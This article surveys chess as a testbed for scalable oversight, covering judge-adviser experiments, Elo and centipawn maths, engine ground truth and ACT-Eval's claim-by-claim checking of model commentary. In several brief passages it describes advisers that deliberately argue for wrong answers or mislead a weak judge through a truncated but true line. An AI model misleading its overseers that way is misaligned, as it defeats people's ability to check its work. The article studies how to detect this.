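# Chess as a test of scalable oversight for language models

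## Scalable oversight and the case for testing it on chess

Scalable oversight, a term from AI safety research, is the attempt to let a less capable judge supervise a more capable system. Companies train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, partly by having people compare answers and then pushing the model towards the kind they prefer. This works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, who studied what strong models learn from weak supervision, argue that future models will behave in ways too complex for people to evaluate reliably, so human supervision of them will be weak.

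A client who hires an electrician must decide whether to accept wiring that they cannot do themselves and cannot really inspect. They can ask for an explanation or pay a second electrician to look for faults, but they may never learn whether these steps helped or only reassured them. A researcher comparing methods of supervision needs to find out every time, and so must use tasks where somebody knows the right answer and withholds it from the judge until the judge has given a verdict.

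*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight* (2022) proposed an experimental design for studying scalable oversight. The researcher picks tasks at which human specialists succeed but unaided non-specialists and current general-purpose models fail. Non-specialists then try to answer correctly with the model's help, and their answers are scored against the specialists' knowledge. In a first trial, participants chatted with an unreliable model about questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, and QuALITY, a timed reading test on long passages. They did substantially better than the model alone and better than they did without it. However, a model that makes mistakes is easier to oversee than one that deliberately argues for a wrong answer.

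In scalable oversight experiments, the judge is the weaker person or model that must decide whether an answer or explanation is good, and the adviser is the stronger one that recommends or explains. The researcher scores the judge's verdict against the ground truth, a correct answer that must come from a source other than the judge. In a debate, two advisers argue for opposite answers, in the hope that each will expose the other's errors to the judge. In a consultancy, a single adviser argues for an answer that may be wrong, and the judge can ask questions. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared both methods with a baseline in which the judge answers the question directly.

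### Notation, engines and ratings

Readers need to know very little chess to follow the experiments. Letters a to h name the columns of the board and numbers 1 to 8 the rows, so every square has a name such as f3. "Nf3" means that a knight moves to f3. Programs often write the starting and finishing squares instead, so the same move becomes "g1f3". A move record lists the moves from the start of a game, so replaying it recovers every position. A line is a sequence of possible future moves that someone cites to support a claim, such as "if the knight goes there, the queen must retreat". Most experiments show the board to a language model as a FEN string, a row of text that encodes one position.

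A chess engine is a program that finds strong moves by searching through candidate moves and the replies to them and scoring the resulting positions. Most researchers use Stockfish, which gives its scores in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn.

Playing strength has a number too, the Elo rating. If player A has rating Ra and player B has rating Rb, then

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

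where a win counts 1, a draw half and a loss 0. Only the difference matters. Equal players expect 0.5 each, and a 200-point advantage brings about 0.76. For a 700-point advantage the exponent is −700/400 = −1.75; ten to that power is about 0.018; and 1/1.018 comes to about 0.98. Over a hundred games the stronger player should collect some 98 points, for example from 97 wins, two draws and one loss.

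Ratings can only be compared within the pool of players that produced them, and the international federation FIDE, the US federation, the websites Lichess and Chess.com, and the lists for engines each have their own pool. The formula also predicts only the results of games, so a player who loses 98 games in a hundred may still be able to spot that the winner has described the board wrongly.

### The commentary test

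Chess allows a simple experiment on explanations. A stronger party explains a move, a weaker person judges the explanation, and an engine then checks the judgment. The experiment has four steps.

1. The researcher chooses a position and has an engine analyse it. This fixes the ground truth and the difficulty. The useful positions are ones in which players of the judge's strength tend to go wrong, since a judge who sees the answer at once has no need of an adviser. The judge first gives a verdict alone, which measures unaided skill.
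2. The stronger party explains a move in writing. In some trials the move is good and in others it is bad. The good moves test the adviser's ability to explain, the bad ones its ability to mislead.
3. The judge, who has no engine, reads the explanation, rates it and says whether to accept the move. This measures persuasion and no more.
4. The researcher scores the rating. The rules show whether a statement such as "the knight attacks the queen" is true, and the engine shows whether the move was any good. This measures whether persuasion followed the truth.

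An invented example shows why the last step matters most. A judge reads 100 explanations, half for good moves and half for bad ones, and accepts 45 of the good moves and 35 of the bad. With 80 acceptances, the adviser looks excellent. But the judge was right only 60 times (45 good moves accepted, 15 bad ones refused), and random guessing would average 50. If the same judge got 65 right without the explanations, then the explanations made the judge less accurate. The share of bad moves also matters. If only one in ten explanations had defended a bad move, a judge who accepted everything without reading it would have scored 90%.

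*ELCK might require nontrivial scalable alignment progress*, a post on the forum LessWrong, contains a related proposal to build a model whose analysis of chess games top human players rate as highly as the best human analysis. The post acknowledges that this version would not necessarily require progress on oversight, because so much excellent analysis is already on the internet, but suggests that harder variants might. Top players are also the wrong judges for testing scalable oversight, unless the model advising them is stronger than they are.

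As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have had weaker human judges rate a language model's explanations of chess moves without an engine and then scored those ratings against one. Several groups have come close, but most replaced the human judge with a program. In *Hallucinations on the Board*, Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues (2026) have a language model with engine-backed tools check commentary claim by claim. *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation* (2026) also uses a model judge with chess tools, on 50 examples that experienced players selected. Work like this can establish how accurate the commentary is, but not whether a person without the tools would notice the errors, which is what matters for oversight.

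The nearest thing to a test on people is *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026). They took 100 puzzles from Lichess, had Stockfish work out the best moves against the opponent's three strongest replies at each turn, and asked a language model to describe the resulting plan in words. A player then read the description and played the puzzle out against replies chosen to expose gaps in the player's understanding. The score was the engine's evaluation of the final position, converted into a winning probability. Most of the players were language models, but there were also human studies. Players did better with the descriptions than with the board alone. The model players generally did better with the raw tree of engine moves than with the prose, so the prose lost some useful information. Cui and colleagues also warn against relying on language models in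 place of human players in such evaluations.

The score measures how well people play after reading an explanation, so it is a good test of whether the explanation is useful. It is a weaker test of oversight, because a person who follows good advice blindly would score well without being able to tell a sound explanation from an unsound one.

### What chess offers

Nobody disputes that chess engines play at a superhuman level. *Reasoning Through Chess* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2025) cites a rating of 3645 for Stockfish in August 2025, on a list that ranks engines against each other. The strongest human players have therefore been in the position that oversight researchers fear for everyone else for years. Viswanathan Anand, a five-time world champion, said in an interview quoted by Cui and colleagues that people can still disagree with an engine, "but we have lost the ability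 to explain why".

The researcher can also choose the skill gap between adviser and judge. Given enough games, chess ratings measure this gap to within a few dozen points, while most fields have no way to measure how much better one expert is than another. Programs can fill either role. The Maia engines, for instance, predict the moves that human players of a given level would make, so a researcher can estimate what a typical judge would choose unaided before recruiting any. Komodo's Dragon engine has 25 skill settings, starting at a rating of roughly 250 and rising by about 125 points a step.

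Claims about a chess position are easy to check. An engine can score the position in seconds, and a short program can confirm whether a move is legal or a piece stands where the commentary puts it. New positions are also easy to produce, which matters because a language model may have memorised famous ones. *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) gives an estimate of 10^47 possible positions. Engines can be wrong, but Cui and colleagues treat their recommendations as ground truth because they consider them accurate enough. That seems right for any position where one move is plainly better than the rest.

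Chess players have explained their moves to each other for centuries, in annotated games, books, lectures and broadcasts. Hebbar and colleagues attribute the popularity of this commentary to people wanting to know why a move works as well as which move is best. A judge in a chess experiment therefore knows what a good explanation looks like, and an experimenter has expert examples to compare with. But this tradition also weakens the test, because a model trained on thousands of annotated games can sound like an expert about any position, including one it has misread. Fluency might be some evidence of competence in other settings, but it is very little evidence in chess.

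### Is the language model the stronger player?

All of this assumes that the adviser is stronger than the judge. That is obviously true when the adviser is a chess engine, but it was false for language models until quite recently.

In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) had more than 50 models play against an opponent that picked legal moves at random. The models could get a list of legal moves at any time, but most could not beat the random mover consistently. Reasoning models, which write out working before they answer, won 45.4% of their games on average. The other models won 0.7%, and about 72% of their games ended with the model failing to follow the instructions for making a move. Against a real engine at low settings, OpenAI's o3 at its low reasoning setting achieved the best rating, about 758. A casual player could have judged that model's chess without any help. Liu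 and colleagues found similarly weak play in more than 800 games among 13 models, none of which defeated Maia-1100, an engine that imitates amateur play.

These results are now out of date. *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a public leaderboard, rates models by their games against each other and against engines of known strength. The ratings below are for some of the main entries in mid-November 2026, with the reasoning effort in brackets where the leaderboard lists one.

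| Player | Rating | 95% range | Games | Moves legal at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | 2243 | 2038–2449 | 13 | 99.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (high) | 2178 | 1973–2384 | 18 | 99.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | 1996 | 1895–2096 | 61 | 99.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | 1867 | 1637–2098 | 11 | 98.2% |
| Maia-1100 (engine) | 1628 | fixed | 537 | 100% |
| o3 | 1334 | 1079–1589 | 27 | 99.2% |
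| Random mover | 400 | fixed | 2003 | 100% |

From o3, released in April 2025, to Gemini 4 Carbon, ratings on this scale rose about 900 points in nineteen months. The leaderboard rates Gemini 4 Carbon at roughly 2130 in FIDE terms, GPT-6 Astra at 1760 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 1650. Gemini 4 Carbon's rating is that of a very strong club player, and the other two models would be competitive in most clubs.

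The figures are rough, because thirteen games is a small sample and the set-up matters a good deal. In *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) played each of their models against eight engines for 32 games in all. They put Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2201 on the Lichess blitz scale, close to the leaderboard's number, but GPT-5.6-Sol at 2071, where the leaderboard has 1587. The two scales differ, since one is based on fast games and the other on slow ones, but that can hardly explain why the gap is nearly 500 points for one model and about 20 for the other. Strength also varies oddly from model to model. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, is rated 378 on the leaderboard at its high setting, slightly below the random mover.

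*Chess Puzzles* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, tests models on 100 positions, each with a single best move according to the chess engine Stockfish. Epoch generated the positions with a program. The first six moves of a game are random, Stockfish plays on at a randomly drawn strength, and Stockfish at full strength then searches the finished game for a moment when the player missed the one good move. A filter removes the obvious captures. The model sees the position as text and must name exactly the right move. When the benchmark launched on 10 December 2025, the best model solved less than 40% of the puzzles.

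Epoch also tested five human players, rated from 1700 to 2400, on random samples of 20 puzzles. They scored between 40% and 75%, and the four who recorded their times averaged two to seven minutes a puzzle. The lowest human score was at least as high as the best model's at the time. The sampled puzzles were also slightly harder, since models score 5.4 points lower on them than on the whole set. The samples are too small to rank the players. Someone who solves half of such puzzles on average will often score 11 points higher or lower on a set of 20, and a player rated 2265 got 50% while one rated 2035 got 75%.

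In October 2026 Epoch AI revised the set and ran every available model again. The original version had put some models at a disadvantage, as several configurations of Claude had often reached their output limit before they submitted a move. Scores under the new version are broadly similar to the old ones, though not exactly comparable. The 40% ceiling describes the models of December 2025 and should not be applied to Gemini 4 or GPT-6. More recent puzzle results look much better, but they use an easier standard. Bhaskar and colleagues gave models 1,000 tactical puzzles from Lichess and counted a first move as a mistake only if it reduced expected winning chances by at least 10%. Gemini 3.1 Pro avoided a mistake in 82.5% of the puzzles and GPT-5.6-Sol in 81.9%.

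Whether the model or the judge is the stronger player depends on the judge. A person with a Lichess Classical rating of about 1540 is 700 points below Gemini 4 Carbon, which gives the model an expected score of 0.98 (error range about 0.95 to 0.99). Masters, however, are stronger than the models. The median grandmaster has a Lichess blitz rating of 2730, according to Bhaskar and colleagues, and should score about 0.95 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. An experimenter could run the commentary test today with an unaided language model, provided the judges are beginners or ordinary club players and the model is one of the few that play well. This would have been very hard to do in mid-2025.

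### Restoring the gap

If the model is too weak at chess, the experimenter can add an engine. The simplest way is to let the model call the engine as a tool while it writes, as Hebbar and colleagues do in some of their trials. Bhaskar and colleagues instead built Queen, a system that connects the network of a strong engine, Leela Chess Zero, to a small language model. At first they kept both parts fixed and trained only the connection, using questions about the board such as which pieces stand on the g-file, what could give check, and what the position would look like after several further moves. Then they had the system explain positions and analyse what would follow the three most promising moves in each. A second language model merged those analyses into a fuller explanation, and Stockfish was used to filter out versions that led to worse moves. Training on the remaining explanations and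 repeating the cycle seven times raised the system's rating from 1782 to 2697, just below that of the median grandmaster.

Queen's explanations did not improve to match its play. A model judge gave it 2.76 out of 5 for its use of chess concepts, which included avoiding invented facts. GPT-5.6-Sol got 3.61, although its chess rating is more than 600 points lower. The judge was GPT-5.6-Sol itself, so the scores may be biased toward its own writing. Bhaskar and colleagues still acknowledge the weakness, and suggest that mistaken descriptions of patterns can survive the merging step and pass into the next round of training. For the commentary test, this means that a higher-rated adviser won't necessarily explain moves better, even when it knows the right one.

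Using an engine also changes the adviser's role, because Stockfish gives the model a score and a line of moves but no reasons, and the model has to supply those afterwards. The judge then rates one program's account of another program's choice. Some future systems may work that way, but this differs from the case in which the adviser picks the move and explains it from its own analysis.

The alternative is to keep the adviser unchanged and use a weaker judge, such as a novice, a stronger player limited to thirty seconds, or a small language model. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight* did something similar by putting a time limit on the reading test. Weak judges are easy to find, and small models can run through thousands of trials. But a judge who cannot picture the board two moves ahead cannot tell a true line from a false one, so their ratings will mostly measure prose style. A beginner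 advised by a club player also may not be much like a grandmaster advised by Stockfish, even if the rating gap is the same, because many people could teach the beginner what to look for. A careful experiment would give the same explanations to judges at several ratings, such as 1000, 1500 and 2000, and look for the rating at which they begin to catch the bad ones.

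## What the rules, the move record and an engine can settle

Chess provides several kinds of ground truth for the commentary test, some more reliable than others. The rules settle whether a move is legal, and replaying the moves settles where every piece stands. Endgame tables give exact results once few pieces remain. An engine's score is an estimate that can change when the engine searches longer. Claims about plans are the hardest to verify, because no program settles them.

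One common opening produces almost all of these within a few moves. The game begins 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5 a6. Each side has advanced a central pawn and brought out a knight, White's bishop has gone to b5, and Black's last pawn move attacks that bishop. In chess notation, "x" marks a capture, and three dots before a move mean that Black plays it. Suppose an adviser recommends 4.Bxc6, taking the knight, and makes four claims.

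| Claim | How to check it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 4.Bxc6 is legal | Apply the rules | True |
| The bishop attacks the knight on c6 | Rebuild the board and look | True |
| 4.Bxc6 dxc6 5.Nxe5 wins a pawn | Play the line further, with an engine | True on a count of pieces at that moment, false after 5...Qd4 |
| Black's two bishops make up for the doubled pawns | No rule or program decides | Open |

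### Legal moves and board facts

Under the Laws of Chess (FIDE, 2022), a move is legal if it meets a fixed list of requirements. For 4.Bxc6, a program has to check that it is White's turn, that b5 and c6 lie on one diagonal with nothing between them, that the piece on c6 is Black's, and that the capture does not leave White's king in check. All four conditions hold, so every correct program will classify the move as legal.

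The claim that the bishop attacks the knight is just as easy to look up, but "attacks" needs a definition. Suppose Black had played 3...d6 instead of 3...a6. The knight on c6 would then be pinned, meaning that it could not move without opening the diagonal from White's bishop to Black's king. Under FIDE's definition, a pinned piece still attacks the squares it could otherwise reach, so the knight would attack d4. *ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025), a set of chess questions for language models, uses a stricter rule for the related word "control", under which a piece pinned to its king controls nothing. An experimenter has to fix such definitions before scoring anyone, or a judge may lose marks for using a word in its ordinary sense.

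A position can also be illegal, which FIDE defines as one that no series of legal moves can reach. Engines do not check for this. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) includes a position with a White pawn on g1, which is impossible because White pawns start on the second row and only move forward. Stockfish scored it at +511 centipawns, although an illegal position has no true value. Several language models also returned a number, while Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected the position and identified the pawn as the problem. Legality therefore has to be checked before the engine evaluates a position. A move record makes this easy, because a list of legal moves leading to a position proves that the position is legal.

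### What the move record adds

A picture of the board leaves out part of the state of the game. A player may castle, moving the king and a rook together, only if neither piece has moved before. In the example, White can castle on the next move. If the players instead continue 4.Rg1 Nf6 5.Rh1 Ng8, every piece is back where it stood after 3...a6, and it is White's turn again. White can no longer castle on that side because the rook has moved, but a picture of the board doesn't show that.

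The board doesn't show repetition either. If the players shuffle a bishop and a knight instead, with 4.Ba4 Nf6 5.Bb5 Ng8, the position after 3...a6 has occurred twice. If they do it again, it has occurred three times, and White can claim a draw. The comment "White can claim a draw here" would then be right, but it would be wrong about the same board after move 3. FIDE's rules would not count the position after the rook shuffle as a repetition, because White's possible moves have changed.

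A FEN string records part of a game's history. It has fields for castling rights, for a possible en passant capture (a pawn capture that is legal only on the next move) and for the number of half-moves since the last capture or pawn move. This count matters because a player may claim a draw once each side has made 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and at 75 the game is drawn automatically. FEN has no field for earlier positions, so a program that receives only a FEN string cannot determine whether a position has repeated.

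All of this assumes that the move record is correct, but records kept on paper sometimes aren't. Trippen (2026) describes *Zugwise*, a program that reads handwritten scoresheets, and separates "loud" errors from "silent" ones. If the program misreads 3...a6 as 3...a4, replay fails at once, since no pawn can advance three squares. If it misreads the move as 3...a5, which is legal, replay continues. The bishop on b5 is then not under attack, 4.Bxc6 is still legal, and the program checks every later claim against the wrong board. Even at 99% accuracy per move, the record of a game with 40 moves by each player will contain 0.8 misread moves on average.

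Trippen's program looks for positions that are legal but implausible, such as one where a queen stands open to capture for three moves while both players ignore it. This check and other changes, including stops for a person to settle disagreements between the two players' scoresheets, cut silent errors from 16 to 1 in simulated corrections of one set of tournament games and from 50 to 13 in another. But a filter for sensible moves would have wrongly changed one real game, in which a player took a queen and deliberately allowed checkmate as a way of resigning. An experienced transcriber also typed up the first set of games by hand. This version and the program's agreed on every move in 34 of 45 games, and comparison with the original sheets revealed errors in both versions. Most chess experiments avoid transcription errors by using games from websites, where the server records each move as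 the player makes it.

### Exact answers from endgame tables

When few pieces remain, a computer can calculate the exact result of every position by working backwards from the checkmates. A position is won if the player to move can reach a position that is lost for the opponent. It is lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. The remaining positions are draws. Complete tables of these results exist for up to seven pieces, including the kings, and cover about 4.2 × 10^14 positions.

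In February 2026 Lichess' *Op1* announced tables for the eight-piece endings in which a White and a Black pawn block each other's path on the same column. The tables take up 63 tebibytes and cover only 1.3% of the legal eight-piece positions, but about half of those that players reach, since such pawn pairs tend to survive exchanges. Lichess does not expect a complete eight-piece set in the near future.

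These tables can settle questions that strong players could not answer for decades. In the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Karpov and Kasparov, only one move, 66...Bh1, held the draw. Analysts took about thirty years to establish this convincingly, and a lookup in the table now confirms it at once. The tables are exact, with two qualifications. They ignore castling, which is hardly ever possible so late in a game, and the new ones measure the distance to a capture, promotion or mate without applying the 50-move rule, so some wins in them are draws in practice.

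A researcher who wants indisputable ground truth could run the whole commentary test on endings like these, but they are a small and rather unusual part of chess. The example position, which still has all 32 pieces on the board, is not one of them.

### Engine scores

Counting pieces is not enough to check the claim that 5.Nxe5 wins a pawn. After 4.Bxc6 dxc6 White has given a bishop for a knight, which is roughly an even trade, and 5.Nxe5 then takes a pawn, so a count at this point puts White a pawn ahead. But 5...Qd4 attacks both the knight and White's pawn on e4, and White cannot save both. After 6.Nf3 Qxe4+ the count is level again.

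A line wins a pawn only if Black has no good reply, so a single good reply refutes the claim, while confirming it requires checking every reply. Whether the claim is true also depends on small details. If White castles first and Black ignores the threat, Nxe5 does win a pawn. The same queen manoeuvre now fails, because when the queen takes on e4, White's rook moves to e1 and pins it to Black's king.

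An engine tries to check every reply to a move. The simplest method examines every sequence of moves up to a fixed number of half-moves, called the depth, and works back from the final scores, assuming that each side always picks its best move. A search to depth 9 will find any checkmate in five moves. But the number of positions grows so quickly that even a program examining millions a second could search only to a depth of about 8 or 10.

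Chess engines search deeper by skipping most moves. According to the Stockfish documentation, version 15.1 at depth 50 considers on average about 1.5 of the 20 to 40 moves available at each half-move. It searches important lines beyond the stated depth and drops unpromising ones early, so it sometimes misses short checkmates that a search of every move would find. A score "at depth 30" therefore does not mean that the engine has checked every possible sequence of the next 30 half-moves.

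Barthelemy (2025), in *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex*, measured how much engine scores change with search depth. Chess960 shuffles the pieces on the back row, which gives 960 starting positions. When Stockfish 17.1 scored all of them at depth 10, the highest score was +5.89 pawns for White, normally a crushing advantage. The highest score was about +1.16 at depth 15 and +0.81 at depth 30. Position 333, which had the +0.81 score, fell to about +0.5 at depth 40 and showed no clear sign of settling. The average over all 960 positions was much more stable.

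Researchers who pick test positions by searching a large set for those where an engine's scores show a dramatic difference will also collect the positions where the engine is most wrong. Barthelemy recommends checking that extreme scores persist at several search depths, and an experimenter could reasonably drop any position whose score changes. Settings also matter, since Stockfish finds the best move slightly less reliably when set to analyse several candidates at once. Researchers should also record the engine version, which Epoch AI admits it could not verify for the Stockfish answers to its chess puzzles.

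Searching deeper does not remove every error. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) tested the engine Leela Chess Zero on pairs of positions that should receive the same score. Leela was consistent most of the time, but in a few cases its scores differed widely. In one position from a master-level game, it recommended a blunder that let the opponent force mate. Such errors would be a serious problem in an experiment where judges choose between two moves a few centipawns apart.

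### From centipawns to winning chances

The name "centipawn" has become misleading. Stockfish's developers now scale the score so that +1.00 corresponds to a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong copy of the engine, while 0.00 means an almost certain draw. People make more mistakes than engines, so the same score means something different in a human game. Lichess converts it with a formula fitted to games between players rated 2300:

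Win% = 50 + 50 × (2 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × c)) − 1)

Here c is the score in centipawns from the player's point of view. A level position gives 50%, so the result works like an expected score. For c = +100, the exponential is about 0.69, and 2 divided by 1.69 is 1.18. Subtracting 1 and multiplying by 50 gives 9, so the Win% is 59.

The curve is steep in the middle and flat at the ends, so raw centipawn loss is a poor measure of a mistake. A move that takes the score from +100 to −200 turns a slightly better position into a worse one and lowers Win% from 59.1 to 32.4, or about 27 points. A move that takes it from +1000 to +700 also loses 300 centipawns, but the player is still winning easily, and Win% falls from 97.5 to 92.9, or about 5 points. A researcher who labelled every loss of 300 centipawns a blunder would penalise judges for accepting moves that hardly affect the player's chance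 of winning.

Winning chances are therefore the better way to decide which moves count as bad in a commentary test, and Bhaskar and colleagues use them for their 10% mistake threshold. But the Lichess curve describes fairly strong players, and a one-pawn advantage probably decides fewer games between beginners than the curve suggests.

### Legality is a weak test of quality

Legality is the easiest check, but it establishes little, as *Generalization or Memorization?* (Tang, 2026) illustrates. Tang gave language models 300 Lichess puzzles in which the player can force checkmate in one, two or three moves, for 600 positions in all. RedPajama 3B, a small general-purpose model, had to name the best move under several conditions.

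In the most elaborate setup, two checkers tested the model's moves before it gave a final answer. One checked whether the move was legal and, if it was not, sent the model an error message listing all the legal moves. The other used an engine to check whether the move brought checkmate closer, and if it did not, the model had to try something else. The model had up to ten tries, and in a control condition it had ten tries without feedback. Tang ran the same tests on ChessGPT, a model of similar size trained on chess text, and compared them with KinGPT, a tiny model he had trained only on positions paired with their best moves.

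| Model and condition | Valid moves | Best moves |
|---|---|---|
| RedPajama 3B, one try | 19.3% | 1.2% |
| RedPajama 3B, ten tries, no feedback | 50.8% | 2.0% |
| RedPajama 3B, ten tries with checkers | 95.3% | 21.2% |
| ChessGPT-Base, ten tries, no feedback | 99.5% | 58.7% |
| ChessGPT-Base, ten tries with checkers | 98.3% | 33.8% |
| KinGPT-Chimera, one try | 99.5% | 84.6% |

A model given ten tries is credited with a valid move if any of the ten is valid, and with the best move if any of them is the best. With the checkers, RedPajama produced a legal move in almost every position but still missed the best move in nearly four out of five. Models with almost identical rates of valid moves also differed greatly in how often they found the best move.

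Even the 21.2% may overstate the model's skill. Tang's two example positions have 33 and 50 legal moves, so picking ten different ones at random would find a single best move 30% of the time in the first position and 20% in the second. The comparison is not exact, because RedPajama used some of its tries on illegal moves, but extra attempts and a list of options could account for much of the improvement. Tang takes the result as evidence that an outside checker is a low-resource substitute for training on chess, but the result clearly supports this only for producing legal moves.

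Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in whole games. One of their models, trained on chess and shown the legal moves, played legally 99.3% of the time, but only 25.9% of its moves were top moves. DeepSeek-R1 played a legal move on only 67.8% of its turns, with formatting errors causing most of the failures, but its top-move rate was 51.0%. A judge who saw only the legality figures would have trusted the model that chose top moves less often.

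### Turning chess questions into checkable ones

*ChessQA* shows how widely researchers can use these kinds of ground truth. Its 3,500 questions fall into five categories, and the source of the answers changes as the questions become more abstract. A chess library computes the answers to questions about the rules, such as listing all the legal moves of a piece or giving the FEN string after a series of up to 15 half-moves. The second category covers standard patterns such as pins and forks, which a program can also detect from the board, sometimes after trying each possible move. For tactics, the benchmark uses Lichess puzzles with short solutions and scores only the first move. Puzzles suit this scoring well because they normally have one best move, whereas an ordinary position may have several that are about equally good.

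A model's evaluation of a position is harder to score, since an answer of +130 centipawns is hardly a mistake when Stockfish gives +160. Wen and colleagues solve this by offering five options, from −400 to +400 centipawns in steps of 200, and using only positions whose deepest stored Stockfish score is within 50 centipawns of an option. This makes the correct answer clear, but it excludes positions whose scores fall between the options.

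The last category deals with explanations. The model receives a position, the move just played and four comments by human experts, and must pick the one written for that position rather than the three taken from others. In the hardest version, an automatic search selects wrong comments that resemble the right one in meaning, and a separate filter admits only comments whose claims are true of the position. This format gives an open question a single correct answer. However, a model could be good at matching comments to positions without being able to write a good comment or tell a deep one from a shallow one.

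When the benchmark appeared in 2025, the best model, GPT-5 with reasoning on, answered 97% of the rules questions correctly but only 40% of the evaluation questions, where guessing would have scored 20%. Many of the models' errors began with misreading the board, and overall results improved significantly when the prompt listed where each piece stood. Newer models play far better, so these scores are out of date.

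### True statements and useful explanations

The claim that Black's bishops "make up for" the doubled pawns is still open, and it is one a chess teacher would make. It is easy to check that after 4.Bxc6 dxc6 Black has two pawns on the c-file and two bishops against White's one. It is also well established that White wins the pawn ending if all the other pieces come off the board, along with White's d-pawn and Black's e-pawn, which is why the doubled pawns are a real weakness. But whether the bishops make up for it depends on how the two weigh against each other over the next thirty moves. An engine score near zero would fit the claim without proving it, because the score covers the whole position and does not show how much the bishops and pawns each contribute. Removing a bishop and scoring the position again would not help much, since that changes everything else too.

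A comment can also pass every check and be useless. "White has a bishop on b5, Black has a pawn on a6, and White can take the knight" is true but wouldn't help anyone choose a move. Programs are much better at detecting false statements than omissions. Hebbar and colleagues found that chess tools made model-written commentary more accurate, but its coverage of the ideas that experts mention remained limited.

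What counts as useful also depends on the reader. A beginner considering 4.Bxc6 needs to hear about 5...Qd4, which a master already knows. Stockfish cannot make this judgement because, as Lichess points out, it can assess whether a move is sound but not how hard the move is to find. An adviser who wants a beginner to play 4.Bxc6 for the wrong reason can do so without saying anything false about the board, by ending the line at 5.Nxe5, where White is a pawn ahead.

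## Checking the claims in chess commentary written by language models

Hebbar and colleagues built ACT-Eval, a system that checks model-written chess commentary one claim at a time, similar to the manual check in the table for 4.Bxc6. Their paper measures how often the commentary is wrong and how often the checker is wrong. The checker's error rate matters more for scalable oversight, because the checker is a language model that understands chess less well than at least one of the models it assesses.

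### From a paragraph to checkable claims

The judge in ACT-Eval is GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, equipped with a set of chess programs. It works in three stages.

The judge first splits the commentary into atomic claims, and divides those into sub-claims wherever a program could check the parts separately. Each claim must include its own context. For example, "After Nh5, White can capture the bishop on g6" can't be checked alone if the previous sentence described White capturing on d7, so the claim becomes "After Nxd7 Nh5, White can capture the bishop on g6". The judge drops history, guesses about what a player was thinking, and vague phrases such as "creates pressure".

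It then checks each claim and must use at least one of the more than 15 tools to do so. Some tools report what stands on a square or list the legal moves. Others list the squares a piece attacks, test whether a piece is pinned or a file is open, play out a sequence of moves, or use the Stockfish engine to score a move or compare two. A claim counts as correct only if all of its sub-claims hold. Claims that no tool can settle, which include most statements about strategy, don't count either way.

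Finally, the judge compares the claims it has verified with a list of points taken from an expert's comments on the same move.

The paper's main example is a comment on a queen move from b1 to e4. The comment says that the move centralises the queen, attacks a bishop on b4 and prepares an invasion along the e-file. The first part is true because e4 is a central square. The second is false because b4 is not on the list of squares the queen attacks. *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation*, which reuses the example, prints part of that list. It includes c4, so a piece there must be blocking the queen. The queen would attack b4 if the row were empty, so a reader who did not look at the board could easily have believed this part. The third part is false because Black's pawn on e5 blocks the file. Only one of the three sub-claims holds, and the whole claim counts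 as wrong.

The judge's rules also require it to take exact statements literally and informal ones charitably. A move is "forced" if every other legal move loses, and "wins a piece" refers to the material count after the recaptures. Under these rules, the earlier claim that 5.Nxe5 wins a pawn should fail. The rule for threats is looser, because a claim that a player threatens a move holds if the move is legal, whether or not it would achieve anything.

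### Three measures

Factual precision is the share of checkable atomic claims that are correct. Hebbar and colleagues also report the sub-claim error rate, the share of checkable sub-claims that fail. The comment on the queen move has a precision of zero and an error rate of 67%.

Recall is the share of the expert's points that the commentary mentions, so padding does not lower it. These points come from a chess book and an online study. Hebbar and colleagues removed annotations that contradicted the engine, had a language model split the rest into single points, and asked experienced players to review the result. Each position has only one expert source, so a commentary that explains the move with a different but equally sound line gets no credit.

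The paper illustrates recall with a position in which Black's queen gives check on h4. The expert points out that White's king has to go to g1 and that Black can then play Rxg2+, which takes a bishop with check and uncovers an attack on White's queen. One model-written commentary makes both points and has a recall of 100%. Another says that the check is the strongest move and leads to a winning attack, but it never mentions Rxg2+, and its recall is zero.

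The zero seems slightly harsh. White has only two legal replies to the check, the king move and Bh3, and the second commentary points out that Bh3 allows immediate mate, which amounts to saying that the king move is forced. The commentary also wrongly lists a queen check on h2 among Black's threats after the king has gone to g1. Nothing would protect the queen there, so the king could take it. Hebbar and colleagues call the commentary's individual claims factually defensible, which is true only if any legal move can count as a threat.

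The third measure compares the commentary's verdict on each move with the engine's. A move counts as bad if it lowers the player's winning chances by more than 20 percentage points and as sound if it lowers them by 10 or less. Hebbar and colleagues left out the 60 moves in between because human annotators often disagree with the engine about those. This left 265 moves, 224 sound and 41 bad. The judge records whether the commentary calls the move good or bad, and commentary that does neither counts as approval.

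Plain accuracy would be a poor score here. A commentary that never criticised anything would be right about 224 of the 265 moves, or 84.5%, without catching a single bad one. Hebbar and colleagues use the F1 score instead:

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

P is the share of the moves called bad that are bad, and R is the share of the bad moves that the commentary calls bad. Without tools, GPT-5.4 called 39 moves bad and was right about five of them. P is 5/39, or 12.8%, R is 5/41, or 12.2%, and F1 is 12.5 on a scale of 0 to 100. Picking 39 moves at random would have caught about six bad ones. GPT-5.4's accuracy over all moves was 73.6%, lower than if it had never called a move bad.

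F1 also has a weakness, because it gives some credit to a commentary that calls every move bad. Calling all 265 moves bad would result in a recall of 100%, a precision of 15.5% and an F1 of 26.8, more than twice GPT-5.4's score.

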